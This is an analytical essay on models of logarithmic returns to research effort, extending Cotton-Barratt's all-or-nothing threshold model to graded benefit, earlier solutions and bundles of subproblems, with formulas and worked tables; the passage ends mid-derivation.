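# All-or-nothing and graded benefit in models of logarithmic returns to research

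## The solved-or-unsolved model and its logarithmic curve

Returns to research are the benefits of putting money or labour into a problem. They are logarithmic when each doubling of the total effort adds the same benefit, so that going from 1 researcher-year to 2 achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The marginal return, or the benefit of one more unit of effort, is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. People who compare causes for charity or careers rely heavily on this pattern because it favours problems that few others work on.

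Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, published a well-known derivation of the logarithmic curve in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The derivation makes the strong simplifying assumption that a problem yields no benefit until someone solves it, and then yields all of it. Many real problems yield graded benefit, which arrives as work proceeds, before any full solution. A half-finished campaign against a disease still saves lives, and a large problem often turns out to be several smaller ones. Graded benefit could make total returns smoother, closer to a straight line, both, or neither, and working out which requires starting with the simple model.

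### A threshold of unknown height

Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and producing a machine superintelligence. Nobody could tell how much work these would take, even to within a factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but a planner can work out how much it would cost.

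In the threshold model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it. Effort short of D achieves nothing, and at D the whole value comes at once. Cotton-Barratt granted that a fixed D is a simplification, since resources differ in kind and researchers have good and bad luck, but he expected such complications to change little. He also granted that some questions break up naturally into sub-questions, but he worried that one of them might account for nearly all the difficulty, so progress on the others would help very little.

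Cotton-Barratt's rough test for real ignorance about D in advance is that, for any X, you should put no more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X. On a logarithmic scale, beliefs this vague form a wide, fairly smooth hump that is close to flat over any short stretch. So he proposed treating it as exactly flat between x, the lowest effort at which a solution is plausible, and y, the highest. D is then log-uniform, meaning that each doubling of difficulty within the range is equally likely. For example, D is as likely to fall between 10 and 20 as between 400 and 800.

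The formula follows quickly. On the logarithmic scale the range has width w = ln y − ln x = ln(y/x), using natural logarithms. A project that has spent effort z has covered the stretch from ln x to ln z. The probability lies evenly across the width, so the chance that D falls in the covered stretch is the stretch's share of the whole:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / w

Differentiating with respect to z gives the chance that one more unit of effort brings success:

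marginal return = 1 / (wz)

Multiplying either by the value of a solution gives a benefit. Within the range, each doubling of z adds ln 2 / w to the chance.

Take x = 1 and y = 1,000, in researcher-years or any other unit. Then w = ln 1,000 = 6.91.

| Total effort z | Chance of success by z | Marginal return at z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 2/3 | 0.00145 |
| 1,000 | 1 | zero from here on |

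Raising effort from 1 to 10 units adds the same chance of success as raising it from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Each doubling adds 0.693/6.91, or almost exactly 10%, because ten doublings multiply effort by 1,024, close to the full thousandfold range. The much-used figure of "10% per doubling" therefore corresponds to a difficulty known only to within a factor of a thousand. By Cotton-Barratt's own test, this still assumes slightly too much knowledge, because any tenfold band inside the range holds a 33% chance. Lowering that to 30% would take a range of about 2,150 to one.

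Cotton-Barratt did not claim that anyone's beliefs are really flat. In his illustration, the flat box stays mostly within a factor of two of the curve it replaces over the central range, and he gave two cases where it would mislead. If a task of unknown difficulty includes a routine part that is sure to cost 1,000, there is no chance of finishing below 1,000, and much of the probability may be concentrated just above it. If a slow but certain method exists at a cost of 100,000, the probability concentrates there instead. The formula also assumes that the problem can be solved. If the probability of that is only p, he advised multiplying the value of working on the problem by p.

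The marginal return can be proportional to 1/z even without the box. Cotton-Barratt also considered starting from complete ignorance of scale and then updating on the failure of z units of work. This gives a Pareto distribution, a power law with a long upper tail. The chance of success from the next unit of effort is then α/z, where the constant α sets how thick the tail is.

### Why no single problem follows the curve

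The expected curve gives the returns that someone predicts before knowing D, and the realised curve gives the returns that actually occur. The realised curve is a single step. If D is 40 in the example, effort below 40 produces nothing, and effort of 40 or more produces the problem's full value. If D is 700, the step is the same but further to the right. Averaging many such steps, with their positions spread log-uniformly, gives the logarithmic curve. At z = 10 the expected benefit is a third of the problem's value, but the realised benefit is never a third, because the project has a two-in-three chance of having produced nothing and a one-in-three chance of having produced the full value.

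Returns usually diminish because people do the easy parts first and the remaining work is harder. Cotton-Barratt's 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold* illustrates this with miners. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and eventually it takes heavy machinery to get a little more. In the threshold model, however, every unit of effort moves the project equally far towards D. The marginal return falls only because each further unit covers a smaller slice of the plausible range of D, measured in doublings.

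The curve is smooth because D is unknown, so information about D removes the smoothness. For someone who learned that D was between 20 and 40, w would be 0.69, and the chance of a solution would rise from zero to certainty within one doubling.

Failure is information too. A team that has spent z without success knows that D is above z, and the chance from its next unit of effort rises from 1/(wz) to 1/(z ln(y/z)). In the example, a team still without a solution at z = 10 should give its next doubling a 15% chance, and one still without a solution at z = 100 should give it 30%. "Each doubling adds the same chance" is therefore true of the plan drawn up before work begins, and not of the prospects of a team halfway through. (With the Pareto distribution the chance per doubling does stay constant after failure, because that distribution has no upper limit for the team to approach.)

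A reader commenting on Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether binary success or failure was a realistic model of technical progress. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was not always a good model and that he planned to explore this. He also planned to look at whole fields of related problems, where he thought the realised curve might be logarithmic as well.

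### How 1/z became neglectedness

The model is influential in large part because it fits the importance-tractability-neglectedness framework, which people were already using to choose causes. The framework rates a problem by how much a solution would be worth (importance, or scale), how readily extra work leads to progress (tractability, or solvability) and how little work the problem already receives (neglectedness). The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had both used an informal version.

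In December 2014 Cotton-Barratt published a sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which compares spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. If the marginal chance of success is k/z, with k a constant, and B is the benefit of having the solution one year sooner, then spending the dollar now is worth kB/z. In this expression, B represents the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness, and k its tractability. Cotton-Barratt said he had not set out to reproduce these three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that the informal method was robust. I think it is fairly weak evidence, because the 1/z follows directly from how he chose to describe ignorance about D.

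 Anyone who starts from a log-uniform D gets a neglectedness term of this form, whether or not real problems behave that way.

Tractability has a modest effect on the result. Under the box model k = p / ln(y/z), where z is present total effort and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. Because of the logarithm, even large errors in y change k fairly little. For a given p, raising y from 100 times present effort to 10,000 times only halves k. Cotton-Barratt tried a version of the formula on nuclear fusion, with annual spending in place of total effort. He assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. These figures give about $22 of benefit per dollar. He listed several assumptions for this version, including that the solution arrives all at once.

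The 2016 talk put the three factors in a more general form. With S for the share of the problem solved, the value of a little more work is a product:

(value per extra share of S) × (share of S gained per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra unit)

The last factor is 1/z. The factorisation holds for any curve because the added terms cancel. It becomes an empirical claim only when someone assumes that the other two factors are constant, which implies that S grows with the logarithm of effort. S is a new quantity that allows a problem to be partly solved, whereas the 2014 model included only the probability of solving it.

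### Ten per cent of what?

80,000 Hours (2017) replaced its qualitative scores for solvability with the percentage of a problem that one would expect a doubling of resources to solve. Its fuller account, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, explains that this number covers both incremental work, such as handing out bednets against malaria, and work that has a chance of dealing with most of a problem at once, such as inventing a new vaccine. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as a certain 10% reduction. 80,000 Hours concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but says that treating them as equal is a good approximation.

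In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) defined tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and took "a 10% chance to be solved with one doubling" as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in resources, to get an expected 10% of the way. Kwa thought that most problems soluble in principle would do better than that, and gave starting a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis as examples. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be practically solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems worth considering therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

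In the threshold model, raising the chance of solving a soluble problem by 1 percentage point with each doubling of resources would require the range of possible difficulties to span thirty orders of magnitude. A rise of 100 percentage points from one doubling would require knowing the difficulty, D, to within a factor of two.

But Kwa switches from a fraction of the problem to a chance of solving it, back to a fraction for the thousandfold case, and then to a chance again for Mars and Riemann. One commenter asked whether the baseline meant ten percentage points more probability of a solution or, for a problem that is "continuous instead of binary", another tenth of the problem solved. When a different commenter pressed Kwa on why returns would be logarithmic, Kwa offered the threshold model with a log-uniform difficulty. That model supports logarithmic returns in the chance of a solution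 but not in the fraction solved, which is zero below the threshold.

If a problem can only be wholly solved or wholly unsolved, the expected fraction solved equals the chance of solving it, so treating them as the same number does no harm. When a problem can be partly solved, the two can differ, and the returns may not be logarithmic. Kwa's own exception is a huge pile of rubbish in a back yard. The cost of paying people to haul it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed, so the fraction solved is a good measure of progress, but the returns are linear. Another commenter warned that the logarithmic model is basically a description of ignorance, and gave the example of funding a COVID vaccine for the world, where going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously achieve almost nothing and going from $100 billion to $200 billion would achieve a great deal.

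The value of a partial solution is a separate difficulty. If a funder pays for exactly one doubling and all work then stops, 10% per doubling could mean that the funder leaves behind a tenth of a solution, or that there is a 10% chance of a full solution and a 90% chance of nothing. These have equal expected value only if a tenth of a solution is worth a tenth of the whole. That may be about right for bednets, but it is badly wrong for a theorem. As Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm (2024), points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, 99 of the 100 steps in a proof are worth far less than all 100 if nobody finds the last one. For some other problems, early progress may carry most of the benefit, so a tenth of a solution would be worth much more than a tenth of the whole.

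## Theory: one problem that pays off along the way

Moorhouse sorts problems by how much partial progress is worth and how well anyone can predict the resources needed to finish. With cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, the next 1% of progress is worth about as much as the previous 1%, even if the programme then stops, because so many people are still poor. A railway is worth almost nothing until it is complete, but the builders can predict its cost to within a factor of two or three. Fermat's last theorem, as it might have looked to Fermat, also yields no benefit until it is proved, and nobody could have guessed whether a proof needed another six months of concerted effort or more than three centuries.

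The threshold model with a log-uniform D fits only problems like Fermat's. The list has no example of a problem that brings benefits as work proceeds and whose full cost is unknown, although such problems are common. When people try to wipe out a disease, for example, each local success saves lives, but nobody knows at the start what it will cost to clear the last pockets of infection.

### What goes wrong at the margin

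Moorhouse mainly criticized treating a best guess about D as if it were a fact. Suppose D could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, the rest of the world will spend 100 units of effort, and a group of donors can add 20. If the donors' best guess is 110, and they forget how rough it is, they will conclude that the whole value of a solution depends on them. In the threshold model, their 20 units raise the chance of success by ln(120/100)/6.91, or 2.6 percentage points. Moorhouse suspected that people overrate their chance of making the difference in this way, particularly on big AI problems. He recommended "moderate fatalism", the view that you will probably not make the difference, but that a small chance of doing so can still justify the work. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment that the same mistake can also lead people to underrate their chance. Donors whose best guess was 150 would give up,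 although their 20 units would still raise the chance of success by 2.6 points.

All-or-nothing problems also fit awkwardly into the importance-tractability-neglectedness framework, which requires deciding what "10% of the problem" means. If it means 10% of the needed effort, importance (the value of a little more progress) is zero until the last step. If it means 10% of the achievable benefit, importance is constant but tractability is zero until the last step. Either way, a funder who looks only at the next unit of effort sees no reason to begin a project that might be well worth finishing.

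When D is unknown, the factor that was zero has a large chance of being zero and a small chance of being enormous. Estimating the factors separately and multiplying their averages can then be misleading. Moorhouse illustrates this with a sealed box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000 and is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. (The post mistakenly gives ten times these amounts.) The true figure is less than $1, because the puzzle with the large prize is never the easy one.

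Moorhouse listed what the simple model leaves out and invited others to extend it. The first omission on the list is that a partial solution, or progress beyond the obvious finishing line, may have some value. The extension below is new, not taken from Moorhouse or Cotton-Barratt, and changes only one thing in the threshold model.

### Replacing the step with a curve

Let the value curve g(u) be the share of a problem's value that people have obtained once they have spent a share u of the effort needed to solve it. The curve starts at g(0) = 0, never falls, reaches g(1) = 1 when the problem is solved, and stays at 1 afterward. In the threshold model, g(u) = 0 for every u below 1. If value grows in proportion to effort until the problem is solved, g(u) = u up to that point.

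If the difficulty is D and total effort is z, the value so far is g(z/D). Nobody knows D in advance, so the expected value is the average of g(z/D) over the possible difficulties. When D is log-uniform between x and y, the probability that it lies in a small interval dD is dD/(wD), where w = ln(y/x) as before. The average is therefore

expected value at z = (1/w) ∫ g(z/D) dD/D, for D from x to y

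Substituting u = z/D turns this into

expected value at z = (1/w) ∫ g(u) du/u, for u from z/y to z/x

Effort z now appears only in the limits of the integral, so differentiating leaves the value of g at the two ends:

marginal return = [g(z/x) − g(z/y)] / (wz)

g(z/x) is the value people would have by now if the problem were as easy as it could be, and g(z/y) is the value if it were as hard as it could be. The marginal return is the threshold model's 1/(wz) multiplied by the difference between these two values.

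In the middle of a wide range, that gap is almost exactly 1, because total effort is far above x, where the easiest version of the problem would be finished, and far below y, where the hardest version would be finished. The marginal return is then about 1/(wz) whatever the shape of g, the same as for an all-or-nothing problem. People who expect the benefits to come early, late or only at the end should therefore all predict nearly the same return from the next unit of effort.

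This is less strange if you think of graded benefit as a series of all-or-nothing parts. Suppose half the value arrives after 10% of the needed effort, and the other half on completion. If D is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000, the effort needed for the first half is log-uniform between 0.1 and 100. Each half has its own logarithmic curve, with half the original slope of 1/(wz). Between 1 and 100 both curves are rising, so their slopes add up to 1/(wz). Only the first half can arrive between 0.1 and 1, and only the second can arrive between 100 and 1,000, so the marginal return in those ranges is half of 1/(wz). The parts all depend on the same unknown D, whereas separate subproblems may each have a different difficulty.

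This argument also works without the flat box. If beliefs about D form a hump on the logarithmic scale, the graded problem's returns are an average of several copies of that hump, each shifted towards lower effort. The average is wider and smoother than the original hump, and it is still nearly flat wherever the original was.

### Worked figures

A convenient family of value curves is g(u) = u^a, for u up to 1. With a = 1 the benefit is proportional to progress, with a below 1 most of it comes early, and with a above 1 most of it comes late. For z between x and y the marginal return is

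[1 − (z/y)^a] / (wz)

Taking a = 1, x = 1 and y = 1,000 gives the following.

| Total effort z | Expected value, threshold | Expected value, graded | Marginal return, threshold | Marginal return, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.0145 | 0.0143 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.00145 | 0.00130 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.00029 | 0.00014 |

At z = 10, the graded problem has yielded much more in expectation than the all-or-nothing problem, but another unit of effort is worth almost the same in both models. The difference of roughly 0.14 in expected value arises at very low effort and persists through the middle of the range. Proportional benefit is as good as multiplying total effort by e^(1/a), which is about 2.7 for a = 1, 7.4 for a = 1/2 and 1.4 for a = 3.

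The graded model's head start has to disappear by the top of the range, because a finished problem is worth the same in both models. This is why the marginal return at z = 500 is half as large in the graded model as in the threshold model. If the problem is still unfinished at that point, the graded model has already counted most of its value, so finishing it adds little. Whether the benefit is graded therefore matters a great deal to a funder who comes late to a large effort, but matters little to one who comes in the middle.

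Below x the comparison reverses, because effort achieves nothing in the threshold model but produces benefit from the first unit in the graded problem. When a = 1, the graded problem's marginal return below x is (1/x − 1/y)/w. This does not depend on z, so expected returns are linear until total effort reaches x. For other values of a, expected returns follow the shape of g, rising ever faster if a is above 1 and flattening from the start if it is below 1.

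So graded benefit smooths the expected curve at its ends, where the threshold model starts suddenly at x and stops suddenly at y. It makes the curve more linear only at the bottom, and only if the value curve is a straight line. The realised curve changes much more, because it is g instead of a single step. If D is 40 and a = 1, each unit of effort up to 40 delivers one-fortieth of the value.

A set of straight lines can average out to a logarithmic curve. At effort z, a problem with D below z is finished and yields nothing more, while a problem with a larger D yields 1/D for each further unit of effort. As z rises, more of the possible problems are finished, and those that remain are the difficult ones, with the shallowest lines. The expected marginal return falls for both reasons, even though the marginal return on each problem stays constant until that problem is finished.

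Many real value curves are more complicated than u^a. *Concave and convex altruism* describes a gold deposit below the surface. Most of the early effort goes into digging down to it, then the miners extract the gold that is easiest to reach, and after that each further ounce takes more work, so the output follows an S-shape. A footnote suggests that if a curve has a sudden jump at an unknown point, the curve predicted beforehand will look smoother. The formula for the marginal return makes this smoothing precise for a curve of any shape. It also covers value gained after the point where the problem seems finished. If g keeps rising until people have spent three times D, the upper end of the curve moves up by a factor of three and the middle stays the same.

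### Value curves that are too wide, and benefits at a fixed price

The result requires the range of possible difficulties to be much wider than the range of effort over which most of the rise in g occurs. With a = 1, the graded marginal return is within 10% of the threshold one when z is between x and y/10. With a = 1/2, the same accuracy requires z to be below y/100, which in the example leaves only the range from 1 to 10. With a = 1/10, half the value comes from the first thousandth of the effort, and z would have to be below one ten-billionth of y. No z in a thousandfold range is that small, so the threshold model overstates the marginal return by more than 10% throughout the range. At z = 10 it is too high by a factor of 2.7.

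Value curves this wide do exist. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* examines how much a plan improves when someone thinks about it longer without gathering new data. One method is to draft many plans and keep the best. Unless exceptionally good drafts are fairly common, the expected quality of the best one grows at most with the logarithm of the number of drafts, and only with the square root of that logarithm if quality is normally distributed. Another method is to look further ahead through a tree of possible moves. Each extra step multiplies the number of branches, so if every step adds the same benefit, the total benefit rises with the logarithm of the effort. Forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather are similar, because each further day of useful forecast needs initial measurements several times more exact.

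In these cases the realised curve is itself logarithmic, or flatter, whether or not D is known. If D is also uncertain, the two effects compound. Suppose each doubling of effort from D/1000 up to D adds the same share of the value, and D is log-uniform between 1 and 1000. The marginal return is then two-thirds of its value in the threshold case at z = 10 and one-third at z = 100, so returns diminish faster than 1/z throughout that range.

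Another, less obvious weakness of the derivation is that it ties every benefit to a share of D, so if the whole problem is ten times harder, the early benefits also cost ten times as much. But the cost of some early benefits doesn't depend on D. A bednet costs the same and protects the same family whether eradicating malaria would take ten years or a hundred. The value of bednets therefore rises linearly with spending until the programme runs out of families to protect, and uncertainty about eradication doesn't make it logarithmic. It is better to estimate such benefits directly and apply the formula only to the rest. The total value of a solution may also vary with D, for example if the diseases that are hardest to eradicate kill the most people, and then a single average value will be misleading.

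### Seeing how far the work has got

The curves so far are forecasts made before work begins. Benefits that arrive along the way usually also give people some idea of how much work remains. Suppose progress is proportional to effort, and after effort z people can see that 20% of the job is done. Then D is about 5z, and the remaining 80% of the benefit will arrive at a constant rate over the next 4z of effort.

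If z is 10, D is about 50 and each further unit of effort is worth 0.02. Going from 10 to 20 units adds 20 percentage points, and going from 20 to 40 adds 40, so each doubling now achieves more than the one before. Had the team seen only 1% done after 10 units, D would be about 1,000 and each unit would be worth 0.001. The forecast return of 0.0143 at that level of effort was an average over all such cases, including a one-in-three chance that the job would already be complete. Observing actual progress shows which case applies. Kwa accepted the general point in the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, replying to one objection by saying that a problem "stops being logarithmic" when we know its difficulty.

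A rough reading does nearly as well. Suppose the 20% is right but the pace of the remaining work is uncertain, so that D is log-uniform between 3z and 10z. If the rest arrives evenly, the expected return from each further unit of effort is 0.199/z, compared with 0.2/z when D is exactly 5z. It stays there until total effort reaches 3z, the earliest point at which the work could be finished. After that the expected return declines, because the work may already be finished.

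Proportional progress is a strong assumption, though. Teams tend to do the easy parts first, so the first 20% of the items on a list may take only 2% of the effort. Cotton-Barratt's worry about a single sub-question that accounts for nearly all the difficulty applies here, since a team might finish everything else on the list and learn almost nothing about D.

Seeing progress is also different from benefiting from it. The builders of a half-finished railway can see how far they have got, although it carries no passengers. Their expected returns are close to a step at a known amount of effort, and an extra unit of effort is worth most to them if it completes the railway. By contrast, each of a long series of small safety measures might slightly reduce the risk of a rare accident without anyone being able to measure the effect. The benefit is graded, but the team learns nothing about D except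 what it can infer from still having work to do, so the logarithmic forecast, adjusted for that, remains the best available.

Economists have studied visible progress mainly for projects that pay only on completion. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) considers projects such as nuclear power plants and new drugs, where a firm discovers the physical difficulty only by doing the work and knows the total cost only when it finishes. In the model, each dollar the firm spends lowers the expected remaining cost by a dollar on average, but the change depends on how well the work goes, and the expected cost can rise.

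Even so, the early work has a value beyond the progress it makes, because the firm can stop after seeing the result. In Pindyck's example, the first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, so a firm that had to commit to finishing it would refuse. But a firm that can abandon the project after the first phase should start, because it pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an expected gain of $0.40.

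Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, reached a similar conclusion earlier for projects whose final benefit is uncertain. In their model, research passes through a fixed series of stages, each costing money and narrowing the range of possible benefits. Under their assumptions, it can be right to continue even when the expected final benefit is below zero, provided that the benefit's standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the expected remaining cost. This is because later stages may show that the benefit is large, and the funder can stop if they don't.

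They separated this from cases such as oil exploration and the marketing of a new product, in which the developer may skip the remaining stages and take the benefit at once. An early stage can be valuable without delivering any of the final benefit, because it improves a decision. For example, a seismic test can show whether an oil rig is worth building. Neither model yields or needs a logarithmic curve, since the funder decides again at each stage using what the work has revealed. A fixed value curve leaves out this option to stop, so it undervalues the early part of any project whose progress people can observe.

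### Bringing a solution forward

Cotton-Barratt noticed that visible progress raises a difficulty for the original model. Nobody knows how hard fusion power is, but everyone can see that another $100 today will not produce a working reactor today. The chance of immediate success from the next unit of effort is practically zero, whatever the formula gives. He answered that if other people will keep working on fusion anyway, the $100 makes the eventual solution arrive slightly sooner, and that this should be measured instead of immediate success.

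This makes the benefit of effort graded even when the solution arrives all at once. Suppose a problem needs 40 units of effort and others supply 2 units a year, so they will solve it in 20 years. A newcomer who contributes 10 units at the start brings the solution forward to year 15. If the solution is worth the same amount every year, the newcomer's benefit is five extra years of having it, or half a year per unit, with no threshold to reach. Replying to Cotton-Barratt's comment on *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Moorhouse agreed that returns can be smooth in this way "even under certainty" about D.

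In general, if others are spending R a year when the solution arrives, an extra dollar spent now brings it forward by 1/R years. If each year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth B/R. Cotton-Barratt assumed that annual spending grows at a steady rate f, so it is always about f times the total spent so far. If the solution arrives when the total reaches D, annual spending is then about fD, and the extra dollar turns out to have been worth about B/(fD).

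This is the same dependence on D as in the graded problem with g(u) = u, where each unit of effort is worth 1/D of the total. An all-or-nothing problem whose solution brings a steady stream of benefits, and which others will eventually solve, therefore has the same expected marginal returns as a problem that pays off in proportion to progress. Averaging over a log-uniform D between the present total z and an upper limit y, with a probability p of success by y, gives

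value of an extra dollar = pB / (R₀ ln(y/z)) × (1 − z/y)

where R₀ is present annual spending. The growth rate has cancelled out. Cotton-Barratt dropped the last bracket, which is close to 1 when y is far above z, and recommended the rest for quick estimates. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* offers this kind of simple model to other people as a way of getting to about the right order of magnitude.

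This is the formula behind his fusion estimate of about $22 per dollar. On the same assumptions, the value of an extra dollar depends on how difficult fusion is. If fusion were about to be solved, an extra dollar would be worth $200, which is the yearly benefit divided by yearly spending. If fusion needed ten times the spending so far, the dollar would be worth $20, and at a hundred times, $2. The $22 is an average over such cases, halved for the chance that the money produces nothing. The benefit is positive for every difficulty in the range, unlike the single large prize in the threshold model.

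Cotton-Barratt added a smaller benefit, which is that solving the problem frees the money others would have spent on finishing it. He thought this would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. The estimate also assumes that other funders do not react, though he noted that they might give more because the work looks promising, or less because someone else is paying.

The same reasoning explains why a celebrated discovery can be worth little at the margin. If R is large, 1/R is small. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* observes that researchers in a large community often race towards the same ideas, so whoever gets there first may bring an idea forward only slightly. But some inventions came long after they were technically possible, in some cases perhaps a century later, and an earlier inventor would have made a large difference.

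If a solution has to arrive by a fixed date, extra effort helps only if it moves the solution from after that date to before it. Cotton-Barratt's example is a cipher that someone wants to break to read one message, using techniques that will never be useful again. If the message matters only until Friday, a solution on Wednesday is worth no more than one on Thursday, and a solution on Saturday is worthless. The threshold model therefore applies again, with z standing for all the effort people will have spent by the deadline. Moorhouse's model does not include time and implicitly assumes a deadline of this kind, so "solved" means solved by some date or before some event.

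Few deadlines are as definite as that. In his comment on Moorhouse's post, Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a technology that people need before a second technology arrives. He suggested that uncertainty about when the second will arrive might smooth the returns out again. If the second technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, finding a solution one year earlier within that period raises the chance of having it in time by 5 percentage points. Each year gained is worth the same, as it was for fusion.

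## Theory: many subproblems whose values add up

The models so far gave each problem a single difficulty, D. A cause such as malaria control or cancer research is usually a bundle of subproblems with different difficulties, and solving one is worth something even if the others stay unsolved. In an additive bundle, the values of the solved subproblems add up, whereas some bundles are worth nothing until every subproblem is solved.

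When a cause splits up like this, its returns may become smoother, arriving in many small steps instead of one large one. They may also become more linear, so that each unit of effort adds about as much as the one before. The first change can happen without the second, because many small steps can follow a logarithmic curve as easily as a straight line.

### Smoother but no straighter

Suppose there are N independent subproblems, each all-or-nothing and worth 1/N of the total. Each has a difficulty drawn log-uniformly between x and y, and each gets the same effort z. The chance of solving each one is ln(z/x)/w, where w = ln(y/x) as before, so the expected share of the total value is also ln(z/x)/w. This is the original logarithmic curve, stretched horizontally by a factor of N because total effort is now N times z. With x = 1, y = 1,000 and N = 100, the expected share reaches a third at a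 total effort of 1,000 units, when each subproblem has had 10. Every doubling of effort adds about 10% of the total value, so the expected curve is no more linear than it was for a single problem.

With many subproblems, however, the result comes much closer to the forecast. If each of N subproblems has a chance p of being solved, the share solved has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N). When p is 1/3, this is 0.47 for N = 1, where the outcome is all or nothing. For N = 100 it is 0.047, so the share solved will be between 29% and 38% about two times in three.

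This calculation assumes that success on one subproblem is unrelated to success on another. But subproblems in the same field often depend on the same tools, the same theory and the same few experts. If each pair of successes has correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(p(1−p)[1/N + (1−1/N)ρ]). As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero, but the second approaches ρ.

| Number of subproblems | Spread if independent | Spread if correlation is 0.25 |
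|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

With a correlation of 0.25, the share of subproblems solved varies as much with an unlimited number of subproblems as it would with four independent ones. Shared difficulty could produce such a correlation. Suppose a field is equally likely to be tractable, with a 57% chance of success on each subproblem, or hard, with a 10% chance on each. The average chance is about a third, but with hundreds of subproblems the share solved will almost always be close to either 57% or 10%.

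The realised curve still rises in small steps in either kind of field. The funder does not know which of two smooth curves the field is on, though the early results should give a good idea. The single large step reappears only if the subproblems share so much of their difficulty that they are all solved at about the same effort.

An experiment with AI agents comes close to this set-up. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five AI models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other areas. It ran each model three times per task and tracked its best score so far. The curves for single tasks included long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but the averages over all the tasks were smooth, and a fitted curve matched them more closely as more tasks were included. The five models still finished at quite different levels, from 31 to 51 points out of 100. Averaging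 over tasks cannot remove a factor that affects every task, such as the model's ability.

The smooth averages also departed slightly from a logarithmic curve. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time fit them with a typical error of 0.39 points, against 0.72 for a plain logarithmic curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between 2 and 4 hours, 4.1 between 4 and 8, and 3.2 between 6 and 12, so its returns diminished faster than logarithmically. GLM-5.1, a weaker model, gained 4.4, 4.5 and 4.5 points over the same intervals, almost exactly the equal gains per doubling that the logarithmic model predicts.

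An additive bundle would produce this kind of S-curve if the subproblems' difficulties were clustered around a middle value on the logarithmic scale instead of spread evenly over a range. The ByteDance researchers preferred another explanation, in which each part of a task that an agent completes helps it unlock other parts. With a suitable clustering of difficulties, the additive bundle gives the same formula as their theory, so we cannot tell which explanation is right from how well the formula fits the data.

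### Cotton-Barratt's argument for whole fields

After modelling a single problem, Cotton-Barratt considered fields that contain many problems. He argued that the realised returns in these fields, not just the expected returns, should be roughly logarithmic. His main example was a research field, but he also had in mind lobbying for a range of related policies and making a series of improvements in an industry.

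He assumed that the problems are one-off and not too similar, and that their difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumed that harder problems are not systematically worth more or less than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. He thought these assumptions described many real fields reasonably well, but accepted that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the largest benefits.

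The returns also depend on the order in which people tackle the problems. If they knew everything, they would tackle the problems in order of benefit relative to cost, starting with the highest. If they knew only the difficulties, they would tackle the easiest first. If they knew nothing, they would work on all the unsolved problems in parallel, with equal effort on each. Researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expected their efficiency to lie between the two extremes.

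The argument is simplest when the easiest problems are solved first. Suppose a field has ten problems of difficulty 10, ten of difficulty 100 and ten of difficulty 1,000. Each batch yields roughly the same benefit, because benefit is unrelated to difficulty, but the batches take 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of effort. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds the same benefit. This logarithm comes from real differences between problems, so it would remain even if everyone knew every difficulty in advance, unlike the one in the single-problem model, which came from ignorance about D.

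Choosing problems by benefit per unit of effort gives a similar curve to solving the easiest first, as long as benefits vary much less than difficulties. In the middle of the range, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit under both methods, and knowing the benefits only adds a fixed amount to the total. For example, if half the problems are worth 0.2 and the other half 1.8, with no relation to difficulty, knowing each problem's worth is equivalent to having about 44% more effort to spend.

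### The easiest-first curve

The easiest-first curve has a simple formula when the problems are equally valuable. Suppose N of them lie evenly along the logarithmic scale between x and y. Then there are c = N/w problems for each unit of that scale, which means for each 2.72-fold rise in difficulty. By the time people have solved every problem up to difficulty d, the number solved is

S = c ln(d/x)

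A small interval dD contains c dD/D problems. Each costs D, so the interval costs c dD, and everything up to difficulty d costs

C = c(d − x)

Eliminating d gives the number solved for a total effort of C:

S = c ln(1 + C/(cx))

marginal return = 1/(x + C/c)

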